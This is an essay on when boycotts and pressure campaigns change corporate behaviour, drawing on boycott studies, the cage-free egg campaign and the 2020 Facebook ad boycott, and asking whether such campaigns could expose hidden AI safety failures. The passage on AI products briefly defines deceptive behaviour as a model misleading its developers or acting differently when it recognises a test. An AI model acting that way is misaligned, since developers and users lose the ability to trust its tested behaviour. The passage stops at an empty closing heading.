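# When public pressure campaigns change corporate behavior, and whether they can reach hidden AI failures

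## How campaigns put pressure on companies, and how often they win

A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a named company change a practice by making that practice more damaging to the company. The best-known form is the boycott, in which campaigners ask customers to stop buying. Campaigners also hold street protests, write open letters, publish scorecards that rank companies, and file shareholder resolutions, which a company's owners vote on. British opponents of slavery were already using boycotts in the eighteenth century, and the American civil rights movement combined them with sit-ins to desegregate lunch counters in the South. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (Brayden King, 2011) cites an estimate that boycotts became four times as common between 1985 and 1993.

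The classic campaign starts from something outsiders can see, such as a television advertisement or dolphins dying in tuna nets. But campaigns against artificial intelligence (AI) companies often concern practices that are hidden from them, such as whether a developer tested a system properly before selling it. Whether pressure can work in these cases depends a good deal on how and how often it works elsewhere.

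### Who campaigns, and what a firm stands to lose

Many kinds of people start campaigns. Among the US boycotts that King collected for 1990 to 2005, religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23 percent, and many of those boycotts came from the religious right. Racial discrimination accounted for 13 percent, the environment for 11, labor issues for 10 and product problems for 9. Some sponsors had up to a million members. Others were barely organisations, such as the group of Dallas police officers who led a boycott of Warner Records in 1992 over the rap song "Cop Killer". Employees and shareholders campaign too. Few campaigners have much formal say in what the company does, so they depend on getting other people to react.

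"The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). He explained that shoppers buy out of habit and that boycotters are often not customers anyway. Activists from the animal rights group PETA, for example, would not have bought much fried chicken from KFC. King and his colleagues also compared what people said with what they bought. People who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who had not supported it, he told Kellogg Insight in *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019).

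One exception is SoulCycle, an American chain of exercise studios, which lost business in August 2019 after news broke that the chair of its parent company was holding a fundraiser for President Trump. King's explanation is that its classes were a social event for people of similar politics, so attending looked bad in front of friends. Sales can also rise when supporters of a company's stance organise a "buycott", deliberately buying more. The marketing professor Anna Tuchman told Kellogg Insight, in *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, that buycotts have become more frequent.

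Most campaigns damage a company's reputation rather than its revenue. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, boycotted Heinz over the dolphins killed in catching its Star-Kist tuna, the group's director did not claim that revenue would fall much. He reasoned that Heinz wanted to look healthy and caring, and that a reputation for slaughtering dolphins would badly undermine that image (McDonnell and King, 2013, *Keeping up Appearances*).

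A bad reputation then costs a company money in slower ways. Investors may lose confidence, and the share price may fall. Recruits may look elsewhere, and staff morale may drop. King adds that the company may lose distributors and suppliers, which it keeps partly through its good image, and may face new regulation. Shareholders can also apply pressure from inside, even when they lose the vote. In 2011 an activist group filed a resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups. The resolution failed, but it drew enough votes to get management's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its US stores within two years, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

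### When conceding is the cheaper choice

A company concedes, meaning it publicly agrees to some or all of a campaign's demands, when the expected loss from holding out exceeds the loss from conceding. The expected loss from holding out is the sum of these possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose campaigners want a food company to drop a cheap ingredient, which would cost the company $30 million (all numbers here are invented). The company expects to lose $100 million in business, staff and goodwill if the campaign becomes a national story, and $2 million if it doesn't. Managers put the chance of a national story at 20 percent, so refusing would cost an average of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = $21.6 million. That is less than $30 million, so the company refuses. If a celebrity then joins the campaign and the chance rises to 40 percent, the average cost of refusing rises to 0.4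 × 100 + 0.6 × 2 = $41.2 million, which is more than the cost of conceding. Conceding becomes the cheaper choice once the chance passes about 29 percent.

Managers could also keep the ingredient in the food, appoint an ethics officer and publish an annual responsibility report. Suppose this costs $3 million and calms reporters enough to lower the chance of a national story to 10 percent. The expected cost is then 3 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = $14.8 million, which is less than the cost of either conceding or holding out.

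This arithmetic is crude, since no manager knows these probabilities to within ten percentage points, but it shows how campaigners can influence the decision. They can make a national story more likely or more damaging, or they can ask for something cheaper. Pulling an advertisement costs almost nothing, while giving up caged hens means paying more for every egg. A company that alone knows about a fault in its product faces a related calculation when deciding whether to reveal it.

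A campaign can end in three main ways. The company may change the practice, as Toyota did in 2001 when Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted it over an advertisement that the group considered a racial stereotype. Toyota soon pulled the advertisement and promised to spend 35 percent more with minority businesses. A company may also absorb a campaign by granting a promise, an office or a report while leaving the disputed practice largely the same. Burger King came close to this when it answered a 1990 boycott over the television shows it sponsored with newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". Or a company may outlast a campaign by conceding little and waiting until attention fades. King describes a boycott of the toy maker Ertl, over a designer's remarks about people with HIV, in which coverage quickly dried up and the share price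 appeared not to move.

How campaigners word their demands matters a lot. A demand is checkable if an outsider can tell whether the company has met it, as with "Withdraw this advertisement." A company can answer an uncheckable demand, such as "Take safety more seriously," by appointing an ethics officer.

A company that absorbs pressure by setting up a committee or publishing a report may still change later. McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and recorded the boycotts and shareholder resolutions aimed at each. Over that time the share of firms with a board-level committee on social responsibility rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the share publishing a social responsibility report rose from almost none to about 26 percent. King argued in Kellogg Insight that such gestures tend to be permanent and to grow, because a company that has to fill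 a 200-page report must hire people who understand the subject, sometimes former activists, and they become advocates inside the company. His example is Nike, which denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years, then adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and created a responsibility committee in 2001.

This is plausible, and it is a reason not to dismiss every committee as cosmetic. But the percentages count only committees and reports, and one well-known company is weak evidence that these lead companies to change their practices.

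### Attention, and faults that nobody can see

Every probability in the food company's calculation depended on salience, which is how much attention an issue holds among the people whose reaction a company fears. In his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of business power on a narrower version, political salience. He defined it as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other issues, in a passage quoted in *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book. His main cases were the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter enormously to managers but which most voters ignore. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), the book's last chapter, summarizes the finding that business power falls as political salience rises.

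Low public attention favors business partly because legislators and reporters tend to defer to managers, who know far more about their industry. Companies can also afford good lobbyists. When the public isn't watching, these advantages decide the outcome. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds the role of expert committees. When governments hand a technical question to specialists, many of those specialists are managers or people chosen by companies, and nobody objects if the public is ignoring the subject. Once people are paying attention, a company has to defend itself in public, where a simple charge often beats a complicated answer. The public can follow only a few issues at a time, so Culpepper expects it to discipline business on those and not on the rest. Issues get that attention through press coverage.

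He was writing about laws rather than voluntary concessions by companies, so applying the theory to pressure campaigns goes beyond what he argued in that book. Doing so seems reasonable given what King found about coverage, described below. The theory also suggests a problem for AI safety, which is technical, depends heavily on company expertise, and competes for attention with everything else in the news.

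Scandals can draw public attention to a subject that had received little. Culpepper and Taeku Lee have studied this for almost a decade, surveying nearly 70,000 people in six countries, and they described the results in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. In their experiments, people who read a real news story about a corporate scandal were more in favor of regulating companies than people who had not read it. This held across countries and industries. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to work best, but mostly they did no better than a plain account of what the company had done.

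Their account of Goldman Sachs in 2010 shows how a private matter can become public. The bank was selling clients products tied to risky mortgages while trying to get such debts off its own books. Few voters could have followed the details. Senator Carl Levin's committee subpoenaed the bank's emails, found that employees had crudely described one product as a terrible deal, and read their words aloud at a hearing. According to Culpepper, Republican resistance to the pending Dodd-Frank financial reform collapsed within days, although the senators had not changed their minds. The effect partly wore off. In 2018 Washington exempted a group of smaller banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from some of the law's requirements, and Silicon Valley Bank had its own crisis in 2023.

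Unlike Levin, a boycotter has no subpoena, and this matters more for some products than for others. Economists sort goods by what the buyer can find out about them. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns how it tastes only by drinking it. Phillip Nelson drew that distinction in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the replaced part was broken. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out this classification and also discuss medical treatment and taxi rides as credence goods.

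A hidden failure is a fault that customers and the public cannot observe, even after using the product. Competition does not reliably eliminate such faults. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modeled a market in which customers cannot assess the service they need, either before or after buying it, and proved that every equilibrium of the model involves fraud. Real markets have remedies that an abstract model may leave out, such as lawsuits, licences and audits, in which someone outside the team responsible for a company's practice or product inspects it. Without remedies like these, a campaign about a hidden failure has little evidence to show reporters.

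Some qualities of AI products are easy to see. Anyone can look up what a chatbot costs, and a programmer soon learns by using it whether it writes decent code. Other qualities are hidden, and discussing them requires some specialised terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. A system card (also called a model card) is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the developer's tests, the risks and the safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given risk levels. Deceptive behavior means a model misleading its developers or users, for example by acting differently when it recognises a test. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which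 then do the same.

Weak safety evaluations fit the credence pattern well because the developer knows how carefully it tested and the customer does not. Deceptive behavior fits less well. A dishonest mechanic knows that the part was fine, but the developer of a deceptive model may know no more about the deception than its customers do. Pressure can make a company publish what it knows. To uncover what the company has not found, campaigners have to demand better tests, which is harder to explain in a slogan.

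### What the large studies found

The most widely cited numbers on corporate boycotts come from King and his co-authors. Much of this work draws on the same set of cases, boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that major US newspapers reported, so the studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Boycotts win about a quarter of the time. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives 25 percent for King's data, and the later study of 300 companies, which covered 210 boycotts, put it at about 22 percent. King's definition of winning is fairly generous. In his 2011 paper, he recorded a concession if, within six months, the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. His rate therefore measures promises, some of which come to nothing, and it misses the few companies that presumably make changes after the six months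 are up. The share of boycotts that changed a practice could differ a good deal from 25 percent, and seems more likely to be lower than higher.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) compared boycotts that won concessions with boycotts that did not. Heavy press coverage made companies more likely to give in, especially those whose reputations had already declined. Under the concession rule, these companies have less goodwill to absorb another bad story, so each story does them more harm.

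In the 2011 paper, King measured how the boycotts affected share prices. The paper covered 133 boycotts of 189 targets, 177 of which had complete enough data to analyse. For each company, he used 239 earlier trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. He then compared the actual return with that prediction on the day the boycott was announced and the day after, excluding cases where other big company news broke at the same time. On average, returns were 0.46 percentage points below prediction, equivalent to $92 million for a company worth $20 billion. But the spread was wide, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so many targets' shares will have risen.

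Neither the size of the sponsoring group nor street demonstrations nor celebrity support had a statistically significant effect on that first reaction, but the company's own traits did. Larger firms lost more, while firms with plenty of spare cash and firms with good scores on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies lost less.

Campaigners had more influence over whether newspapers kept covering a boycott. Boycotts by large organisations drew further articles at more than ten times the rate of boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity endorsement raised the rate by a factor of 3.9. Demonstrations also increased coverage. The choice of target mattered too, as the most admired companies, whose reputations had at first limited the damage to their share prices, attracted 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked ones. But the number of articles was small overall. The average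 target received 0.59 further articles in the five newspapers that King searched, and the maximum was six.

Share prices tended to fall as coverage of a boycott continued, though a single mention had very little effect. Each earlier article lowered the return around the next day of reporting by 0.63 percent according to the paper's text, or 0.70 percent according to its regression table. The university's press release reported a fall of "nearly 1 percent" for each day of coverage, which is too simple. With other factors at their averages, the model predicts a slight rise of 0.37 percent around a new day of reporting, and this figure falls with each earlier article. Going from an average amount of past coverage to the most in the sample lowered the return by 2.77 percent.

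King uses Disney as an example. In 1997, the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted the company over its poor record of hiring Latino executives and recruited local politicians to endorse the boycott. All the leading newspapers covered it. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.48 percent below the expected level as the coverage continued, and it eventually announced it would promote eight Latinos to top positions.

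King concludes that executives concede to boycotts mostly because of news coverage, rather than a falling share price. In his analysis, a fall in the share price is weakly associated with conceding. Once he adds the number of newspaper reports, that association is no longer statistically significant, while the number of reports is. The evidence for this is slim, because the estimated effect of the share price is the same to two decimals in both versions, and it only just reached the loosest conventional threshold for significance in the first. King notes in a footnote that it made no difference whether the articles were favorable or unfavorable to the company.

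Besides conceding, companies can respond to bad headlines by publicizing their good deeds. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts from the same years and counted firms' "prosocial claims", which an earlier draft of their paper defines as socially minded activities announced in press releases. They compared the six months after a boycott began with the period before. The activities need not relate to the complaint. Walmart, for instance, has donated to local communities after protests against its new stores. Boycotted firms increased such claims significantly, and the increase was larger when the boycott drew more press, when the firm had a better reputation, and when it had already been making such claims. Firms with both a high reputation and a long record of good works tended to respond less, however, apparently because their managers felt protected.

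This is the food company's $3 million option, or an even cheaper one. The company dilutes the bad news without mentioning the boycott, which lets it avoid admitting fault or giving the campaigners any standing. The public may benefit, for example from a donation or a scholarship fund, but the campaigners get nothing they asked for.

*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) examined "corporate campaigns", which are broader than boycotts, waged by social movement organisations in the 1990s and early 2000s. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each condition was present in a campaign and looks for the combinations that accompany success. Wide-ranging protest helped activists when the target was a highly visible firm and when the protest came with supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. Several different combinations led to success,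 and several led to outcomes that suited the company. The method cannot measure how much each condition adds, but the findings give reason not to expect protest to succeed by itself, particularly against a firm that few people have heard of.

Lost government support is the harm from a boycott that outsiders notice least. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) examined boycotted companies' political donations, which in the United States pass through affiliated funds called political action committees. After a boycott, companies gave less, and politicians returned a larger share of the donations. McDonnell and Werner attribute this to the risk of guilt by association, because an elected official who keeps a disgraced company's money is easy for an opponent to attack. Politicians hate giving money back, so even a modest rise in refunds is probably meaningful. *Blacklisted Businesses*,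 a later version of the research, reports that boycotted firms also received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and fewer government contracts. McDonnell and Werner tested whether the damage depended on press attention, the political salience of the issue and the firm's status.

In Culpepper's theory, businesses rely on access and deference when the public isn't paying attention. A boycott seems to weaken both, whether or not the company concedes, so this may be the most important of the findings.

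All of this evidence has the same main weakness, which in the King data is that boycotts were included only if a newspaper reported them. King acknowledges this and argues that it makes his estimates conservative, because the effects of coverage or of a large sponsor would probably look stronger if the sample included boycotts that nobody noticed. He may be right about those effects, but his argument doesn't correct the 25 percent win rate. Boycotts that no newspaper mentioned presumably failed in most cases, so including them would lower that rate, perhaps by a lot. Campaigns that companies settled quietly before anyone called a boycott are also missing, and including them would raise it. King's results held when he corrected statistically for which companies attract boycotts, using the 500 largest US firms as a comparison, but that correction doesn't account for which boycotts newspapers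 choose to report.

It is also unclear whether press coverage helps boycotts succeed. Reporters may keep covering a boycott because they sense that the company is about to give in, in which case the coverage is partly a result of the boycott's likely success. The sampling problem is worse for hidden failures. A fault that nobody has discovered leads to no boycott and no article, so very little can be learned about it from newspaper data.

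The newspapers also date from 1990 to 2005. Protest has since moved online, where it is easier to organise, and it is unclear whether this helps campaigners or companies more. *The Effect of Online Protests and Firm Responses* (2017) reports that online campaigns are more likely than offline ones to catch firms by surprise, and that a company can restore customers' willingness to buy more easily than its own image. That same year, King said he had never seen so many boycotts announced in so short a time, and wondered whether they were losing their effect because nobody could attend to one controversy for long. He suggested that a company might do better to "wait it out" if the news would soon move on. Two years later, he still described boycotts to Kellogg Insight as "pretty effective", but said that those with staying power had an organisation behind them and did not rely on social media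 alone.

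## The campaign for cage-free eggs

An egg from a caged hen looks and tastes like any other, so shoppers who care how the bird lived have to trust the carton. This makes housing a credence quality, but campaigners have still persuaded many companies to change it. By 2024, more than 1,000 food companies had pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, according to Food Turkey's *New data shows 89% of cage-free egg commitments are fulfilled* (2024). Many of the pledges had a 2025 deadline, so people can check whether companies kept them. That makes eggs a better test than King's boycotts, where a promise counted as a win whether or not the company kept it.

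The cages give each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper. Cage-free hens can move around, usually in a barn, but often don't go outdoors. In 2005 students persuaded a campus market to drop eggs from caged hens. Within two years more than 100 college and university dining systems had joined in, although cage-free eggs then cost about 40 percent more. Big food companies followed in 2015, when General Mills, Nestlé, Starbucks and Subway announced plans to use only cage-free eggs. Fortune reported that Target had joined them in January 2016.

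Several charities did this work in different ways. The Humane League and Mercy For Animals, both American, negotiate with companies and campaign publicly against those that refuse. Compassion in World Farming prefers to work closely with the industry. In 2016 The Humane League set up the Open Wing Alliance, which has taken the League's method abroad and now has 84 member organisations.

### From a private request to a public fight

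Campaigners normally start by writing privately to a company to ask for a meeting and propose a policy, and some companies agree at this stage. One researcher recalls that The Humane League's British branch won about fifty commitments in its first year with a single employee, mostly by asking. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the campaigners go public with petitions, protests and advertisements until it announces a policy.

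Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) describes how activists twice pressured the grocer Ahold Delhaize over cage-free eggs. The Dutch company owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant and Hannaford, and is the fourth-largest grocer in the United States. About ten years ago, when activists were pressing hundreds of food companies, it promised that all its eggs would be cage-free by the end of 2025. In late 2024 it moved the deadline to 2032, blaming bird flu, high egg prices and a lack of customer demand. It also declined to commit to regular progress reports.

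Over the following year, many of the largest American animal welfare groups concentrated on this company. They protested at its headquarters outside Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its stores are. In March 2026, the two sides reached an agreement. Ahold Delhaize kept the 2032 deadline, but it set targets for every two years until then, promised to publish its progress annually, and agreed to put up store signs pointing shoppers to the cage-free cartons.

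Josh Balk runs the Accountability Board, a group that tries to hold food companies to their animal welfare policies. He told Vox that the company had gone from "literally doing nothing" to the strongest policy of any conventional American grocer. His group helped lead the campaign, so he has reason to praise the result. Vox's reporter also discloses having once worked at the same charity as Balk. The hens still have to wait seven years longer than the company first promised, but the campaigners gained a way to notice early if the company falls behind again.

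Kroger hasn't given in to the campaign. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that the company missed its own 2025 deadline for cage-free eggs. Animal Equality's *Greg Foran* (2026) describes how Kroger ignored repeated attempts to talk. Activists then confronted the chief executive, Greg Foran, on camera, posted the video and asked supporters to email him.

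### Why eggs were a good thing to ask for

Eggs are one ingredient among many, and the extra cost of cage-free eggs is small. Vox puts it at 19 cents a dozen for the producer. A restaurant chain that buys ten million dozen a year would pay $1.9 million more if its suppliers passed on exactly that increase. A former Humane League campaigner has described the companies' decision as a simple financial comparison, much like the concession rule in the previous section. The campaigner thought even a moderate campaign could easily cost many food companies more than switching to cage-free eggs.

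The price difference matters more to a grocer, who sells the egg itself. In the US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), the average advertised supermarket price of cage-free eggs was between 46 cents and $1.41 a dozen higher than that of ordinary eggs over six weeks in February and March 2026. A grocer who stops selling the cheaper eggs may lose shoppers to a competitor, whereas the price of an egg has little effect on which muffin people buy. This is probably one reason why supermarkets, which sell more than half of American eggs, have lagged so far behind restaurants.

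The demand was also checkable. "Cage-free" has a fairly settled meaning in the trade because United Egg Producers, the farmers' cooperative, runs a certification program for it, which turned twenty in 2026 (Strickland, 2026). A company that promises to follow the program's guidelines by a given year will either have done so by then or not. The former campaigner had noticed that food businesses were happy to say they would "strive" to give animals good lives, but much more reluctant to sign anything this specific.

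### How outsiders check

Certification covers the farm, so to learn what a particular company buys, campaigners rely mostly on the percentages it publishes, which they collect and turn into rankings. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* describes a ranking that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". Government counts of hens provide a check on the industry as a whole but not on any one company.

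This lets a company choose what to measure. The hotel group IHG reports the share of its US hotels "aligned" with its policy, while Marriott reports the share of egg spending at the hotels it manages itself. A company can also buy credits, which pay a farmer to produce cage-free eggs but leave the buyer's own supply unchanged. The airport retailer Lagardère announced that it had reached 100 percent worldwide, but in Asia only 62 percent of that was physical cage-free eggs, according to EIN Presswire's *Open Wing Alliance Applauds Lagardère Travel Retail's 100% Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment* (2026). The Open Wing Alliance celebrated the result even though Lagardère had disclosed the breakdown.

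A company can also stop talking about its pledge. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of this campaigning, complained in 2025 that Subway and Best Western still promised to go cage-free by the end of the year but had not reported any progress for years. Marriott reported its progress but had quietly removed its pledge to reach 100 percent.

### Pledges kept and missed

*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, August 2025) reported that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges with deadlines up to 2024, compared with 89 percent a year earlier. The 92 percent figure is now out of date because it leaves out pledges with a 2025 deadline, which, according to Food Turkey, make up almost 40 percent of all pledges.

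The fulfilment rate is also based on the number of companies rather than the number of eggs, as a commenter pointed out under the online post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. Suppose nine cafés that use a million eggs each fulfil their commitments, and a supermarket chain that uses 91 million does not. The fulfilment rate is 90 percent, but only 9 percent of the eggs have switched to cage-free.

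Something similar seems to have happened in the United States once the 2025 deadlines arrived. McDonald's had finished early, in February 2024, and Balk says fast-food chains and the companies that run university cafeterias have done well. Among grocers, Vox lists Costco, Trader Joe's and BJ's as having mostly fulfilled their pledges, and Target, Meijer and Sam's Club as part of the way there. Kroger, Publix and Walmart are far behind.

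Food manufacturers are split too. According to The Humane League, Hershey, Danone, Hain Celestial and Campbell's now use 100 percent cage-free eggs, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed the 2025 deadline, removed their policies and don't report their progress (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*).

The record is worst in Asia, which has around 60 percent of the world's caged hens. A Humane League employee estimated in the online discussion *Cage free in the US* that probably at most 2 or 3 percent of eggs there are cage-free. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a November press release from advocates, names ten multinationals that promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. IHG reports that 99.2 percent of the eggs at its US hotels are cage-free, compared with zero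 in Greater China. Unilever reports 100 percent in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 percent, from 2023, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in some countries. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered.

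The hens themselves are easier to count. USDA's figures for the American flock are for the end of each year, except the last row:

| Date | Cage-free share | Cage-free hens (millions) | Caged hens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.7% | 37.3 | 256.1 |
| 2018 | 17.8% | 59.9 | 276.1 |
| 2021 | 33.6% | 111.1 | 219.4 |
| 2024 | 38.7% | 120.2 | 190.7 |
| 2025 | 45.8% | 140.5 | 166.0 |
| March 2026 | 46.4% | 146.4 | 169.4 |

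The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share at about 48 percent in May 2026, and USDA (2026) estimated 148.8 million cage-free hens in its July 1 report. Part of the jump in 2025 came from a shrinking caged flock. If the number of caged hens had stayed at its 2024 level, the share would have reached only about 42 percent. Some of the decline in caged hens came from farmers converting their barns, but bird flu also kills hens, and in early 2026 it hit caged flocks much harder than cage-free ones.

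WATTAgNet's *Two-thirds of US flock must be cage-free to meet demand* reported a 2016 USDA estimate that companies would need 213.8 million cage-free hens by 2026 to keep all their promises. The flock has reached about 70 percent of that number, or 59 percent without organic hens, which the estimate seems to have left out. The American campaign therefore fell well short of what companies promised, although about 110 million more hens live outside cages than in 2015.

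### Pledges or laws?

State laws, as well as pledges, account for those hens. Californians voted for Proposition 12 in 2018, and since 2022 it has barred shops in the state from selling eggs from caged hens, wherever the hens live. Vox counts a dozen states with cage-free laws. Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, counts ten in *Tactics In Practice*, plus Ohio, which only stops new farms from installing the cages. The group warns that a surge in pledges after a campaign doesn't prove that the campaign caused it, because companies may have been reacting to laws.

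The cage-free share almost doubled between 2018 and 2021, but the timing doesn't show whether laws or pledges caused the rise, because farmers were preparing for California's ban and also had pledges to supply. The states that ban the sale of eggs from caged hens hold a little under a quarter of the US population. If their residents eat an average number of eggs, these laws require roughly half of today's cage-free flock. Some of the other half would exist anyway, since about a tenth of hens were already cage-free in 2012. By this crude calculation, the pledges account for perhaps 15 percentage points of the national flock, though the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

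The better evidence is that almost all the eggs sold at Costco and Trader Joe's are cage-free, even in states where no law requires it.

Even a perfect split between corporate campaigns and laws would mislead somewhat, because the same movement pursued both. A farmer who has already built cage-free barns to supply McDonald's has less reason to fight a ban on caged eggs, which would guarantee him a market. Laws can also be delayed. Open Philanthropy reports that Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days in 2025 and that Arizona postponed its own by seven years.

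### The costlier request for meat chickens

Campaigners tried the same method to help chickens raised for meat. Companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which a group of American charities launched in 2017, agree to buy only from farms that give the birds more space, better light and litter, and a less painful slaughter. The commitment also requires slower-growing breeds, because ordinary meat chickens gain weight so fast that many have trouble walking. More than 200 American companies signed, mostly with a deadline of 2024. The deadline in the European version was 2026.

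The breed is the expensive part, because a slower-growing bird eats more feed and takes up barn space for longer to produce the same amount of meat. A 2024 study by the consultancy ADAS for the European poultry industry put the extra production cost at 37.5 percent per kilogram. The industry had an interest in a high number, but even half that increase would hurt a fried-chicken chain. The demand was also vaguer. Campaigners didn't yet know which breeds were best when they began, so some companies promised to use whichever ones a certifier approved after further research.

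The compliance record is much worse than for eggs. Very few American signatories met the full commitment by 2024, and they made the least progress on breeds. Exceptions include the Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling, which changed its whole supply before the European deadline. But most of the American companies got credit for several years for a promise they didn't keep, which is close to absorbing the campaign's pressure without changing their practices.

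### What a dollar of campaigning buys

Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar, where one year means one chicken living for a year under the new conditions. The estimate covers both egg and meat-chicken pledges that charities around the world won from 2005 to 2018.

As an invented example, suppose that pledges cover 100 million hens at any time, that companies keep 60 percent of the pledges, and that the campaigns brought the change forward by ten years. The campaigns then affected 100 million × 0.6 × 10 = 600 million hen-years. If the charities spent $20 million, each dollar affected 30 hen-years. If the campaigns brought the change forward by only five years, each dollar affected 15.

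Each of these inputs is open to dispute. Šimčikas had to forecast how many pledges companies would keep, six years before the main deadline, and nobody can observe when farmers would have abandoned cages without the campaigns. Crediting the campaigns with changes that state laws caused would inflate the result. The figure is also an average over the early victories, so it may overstate what a dollar achieves today, when campaigns have to persuade Kroger or Unilever's Asian suppliers. But it leaves out indirect effects, such as making the next law easier to pass.

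A hen-year also doesn't measure how much better the hen's life is. PETA's *Bit of a Shocker* (2026) announced that the group now opposes cage-free eggs, arguing that the barns do little for the birds and sometimes make their suffering worse. Vox's reporter concedes that undercover investigators have found cruelty on cage-free farms but still calls the change a major improvement. The number of hen-years per dollar hardly matters if PETA is right, but if Vox's reporter is right, the campaigns look like a bargain even near the bottom of Šimčikas's range.

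### Copying the method for AI

In 2023 a researcher who had studied several protest movements proposed that AI safety advocates copy these campaigns. The researcher argued that AI had policy experts at one end and small protest groups at the other, but lacked paid staff like The Humane League's, who keep up pressure on particular companies and escalate when talks fail. The researcher also suggested that AI safety donors pay for experienced animal campaigners to come and help.

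The former Humane League campaigner liked the idea but had two worries, the first of which was cost. A food company that switches eggs pays a bit more for one ingredient, so it knows the most it can lose. An AI company that slows down to add safeguards might fall behind in a race for an enormously valuable technology, and the campaigner wasn't sure that this loss had any upper limit. When Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, even Google, with over 90 percent of the search market, treated it as an emergency. A campaign would have to threaten a "ridiculous amount" of financial damage to outweigh the potential loss from falling behind.

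The researcher answered that the race also makes AI companies easier to hurt. If a delay of a few months hurts a company so much, a campaign that threatens a small disruption has a lot of leverage. This made the campaigner much less certain of the original objection. Each argument seems right for some demands. Publishing test results is a small burden, more like switching to cage-free eggs, while halting the training of a new model could make a company lose its lead. The meat-chicken pledges suggest that a company may make a promise that is expensive to keep and then not carry it out.

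The campaigner also worried that nobody had written the demands. "Submit to outside audits" means little until someone decides who the auditor is, what they inspect, and which models the audit covers. Companies would gladly agree to something vaguer. The campaigner suggested creating a trusted certifier, so that a company could promise to run whatever tests the certifier approved and publish the results. Groups now track AI companies' pledges, but they can only check what a pledge spells out. Egg campaigners had an easier start, because the farmers' own cage-free standard was almost ten years old when the big food companies began signing pledges.

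## The Facebook advertising boycott of 2020

People who use Facebook pay nothing for it, so they can't hurt the company by refusing to buy. Almost all its revenue comes from advertisers. In June 2020 a coalition of American civil rights and media groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram for the month of July, in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit. (The boycott of ChatGPT, covered in the next section, asked users themselves to leave.)

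Anyone could find racist posts on Facebook, but outsiders couldn't tell how many there were or what share the company removed.

### Who organised it, and why companies joined

The organisers included the NAACP, Color Of Change, Free Press, Common Sense and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. Another organiser, Sleeping Giants, had already persuaded many companies to stop advertising on the right-wing news site Breitbart. The coalition launched the boycott about three weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Facebook had left up posts by President Trump that many people read as supporting violence against protesters.

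More than 1,100 advertisers joined the boycott. Hill (2025), in *Stop hate for profit*, interviewed several participants and found that many companies had felt pressure from their own employees, especially if they had been slow to respond to the protests in May. Companies that had advertised their social responsibility also worried about how silence would look. Some companies boycotted for longer than the campaign asked. Abril (2020), in *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*, reported that Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were still boycotting in November.

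### Why it cost Facebook so little

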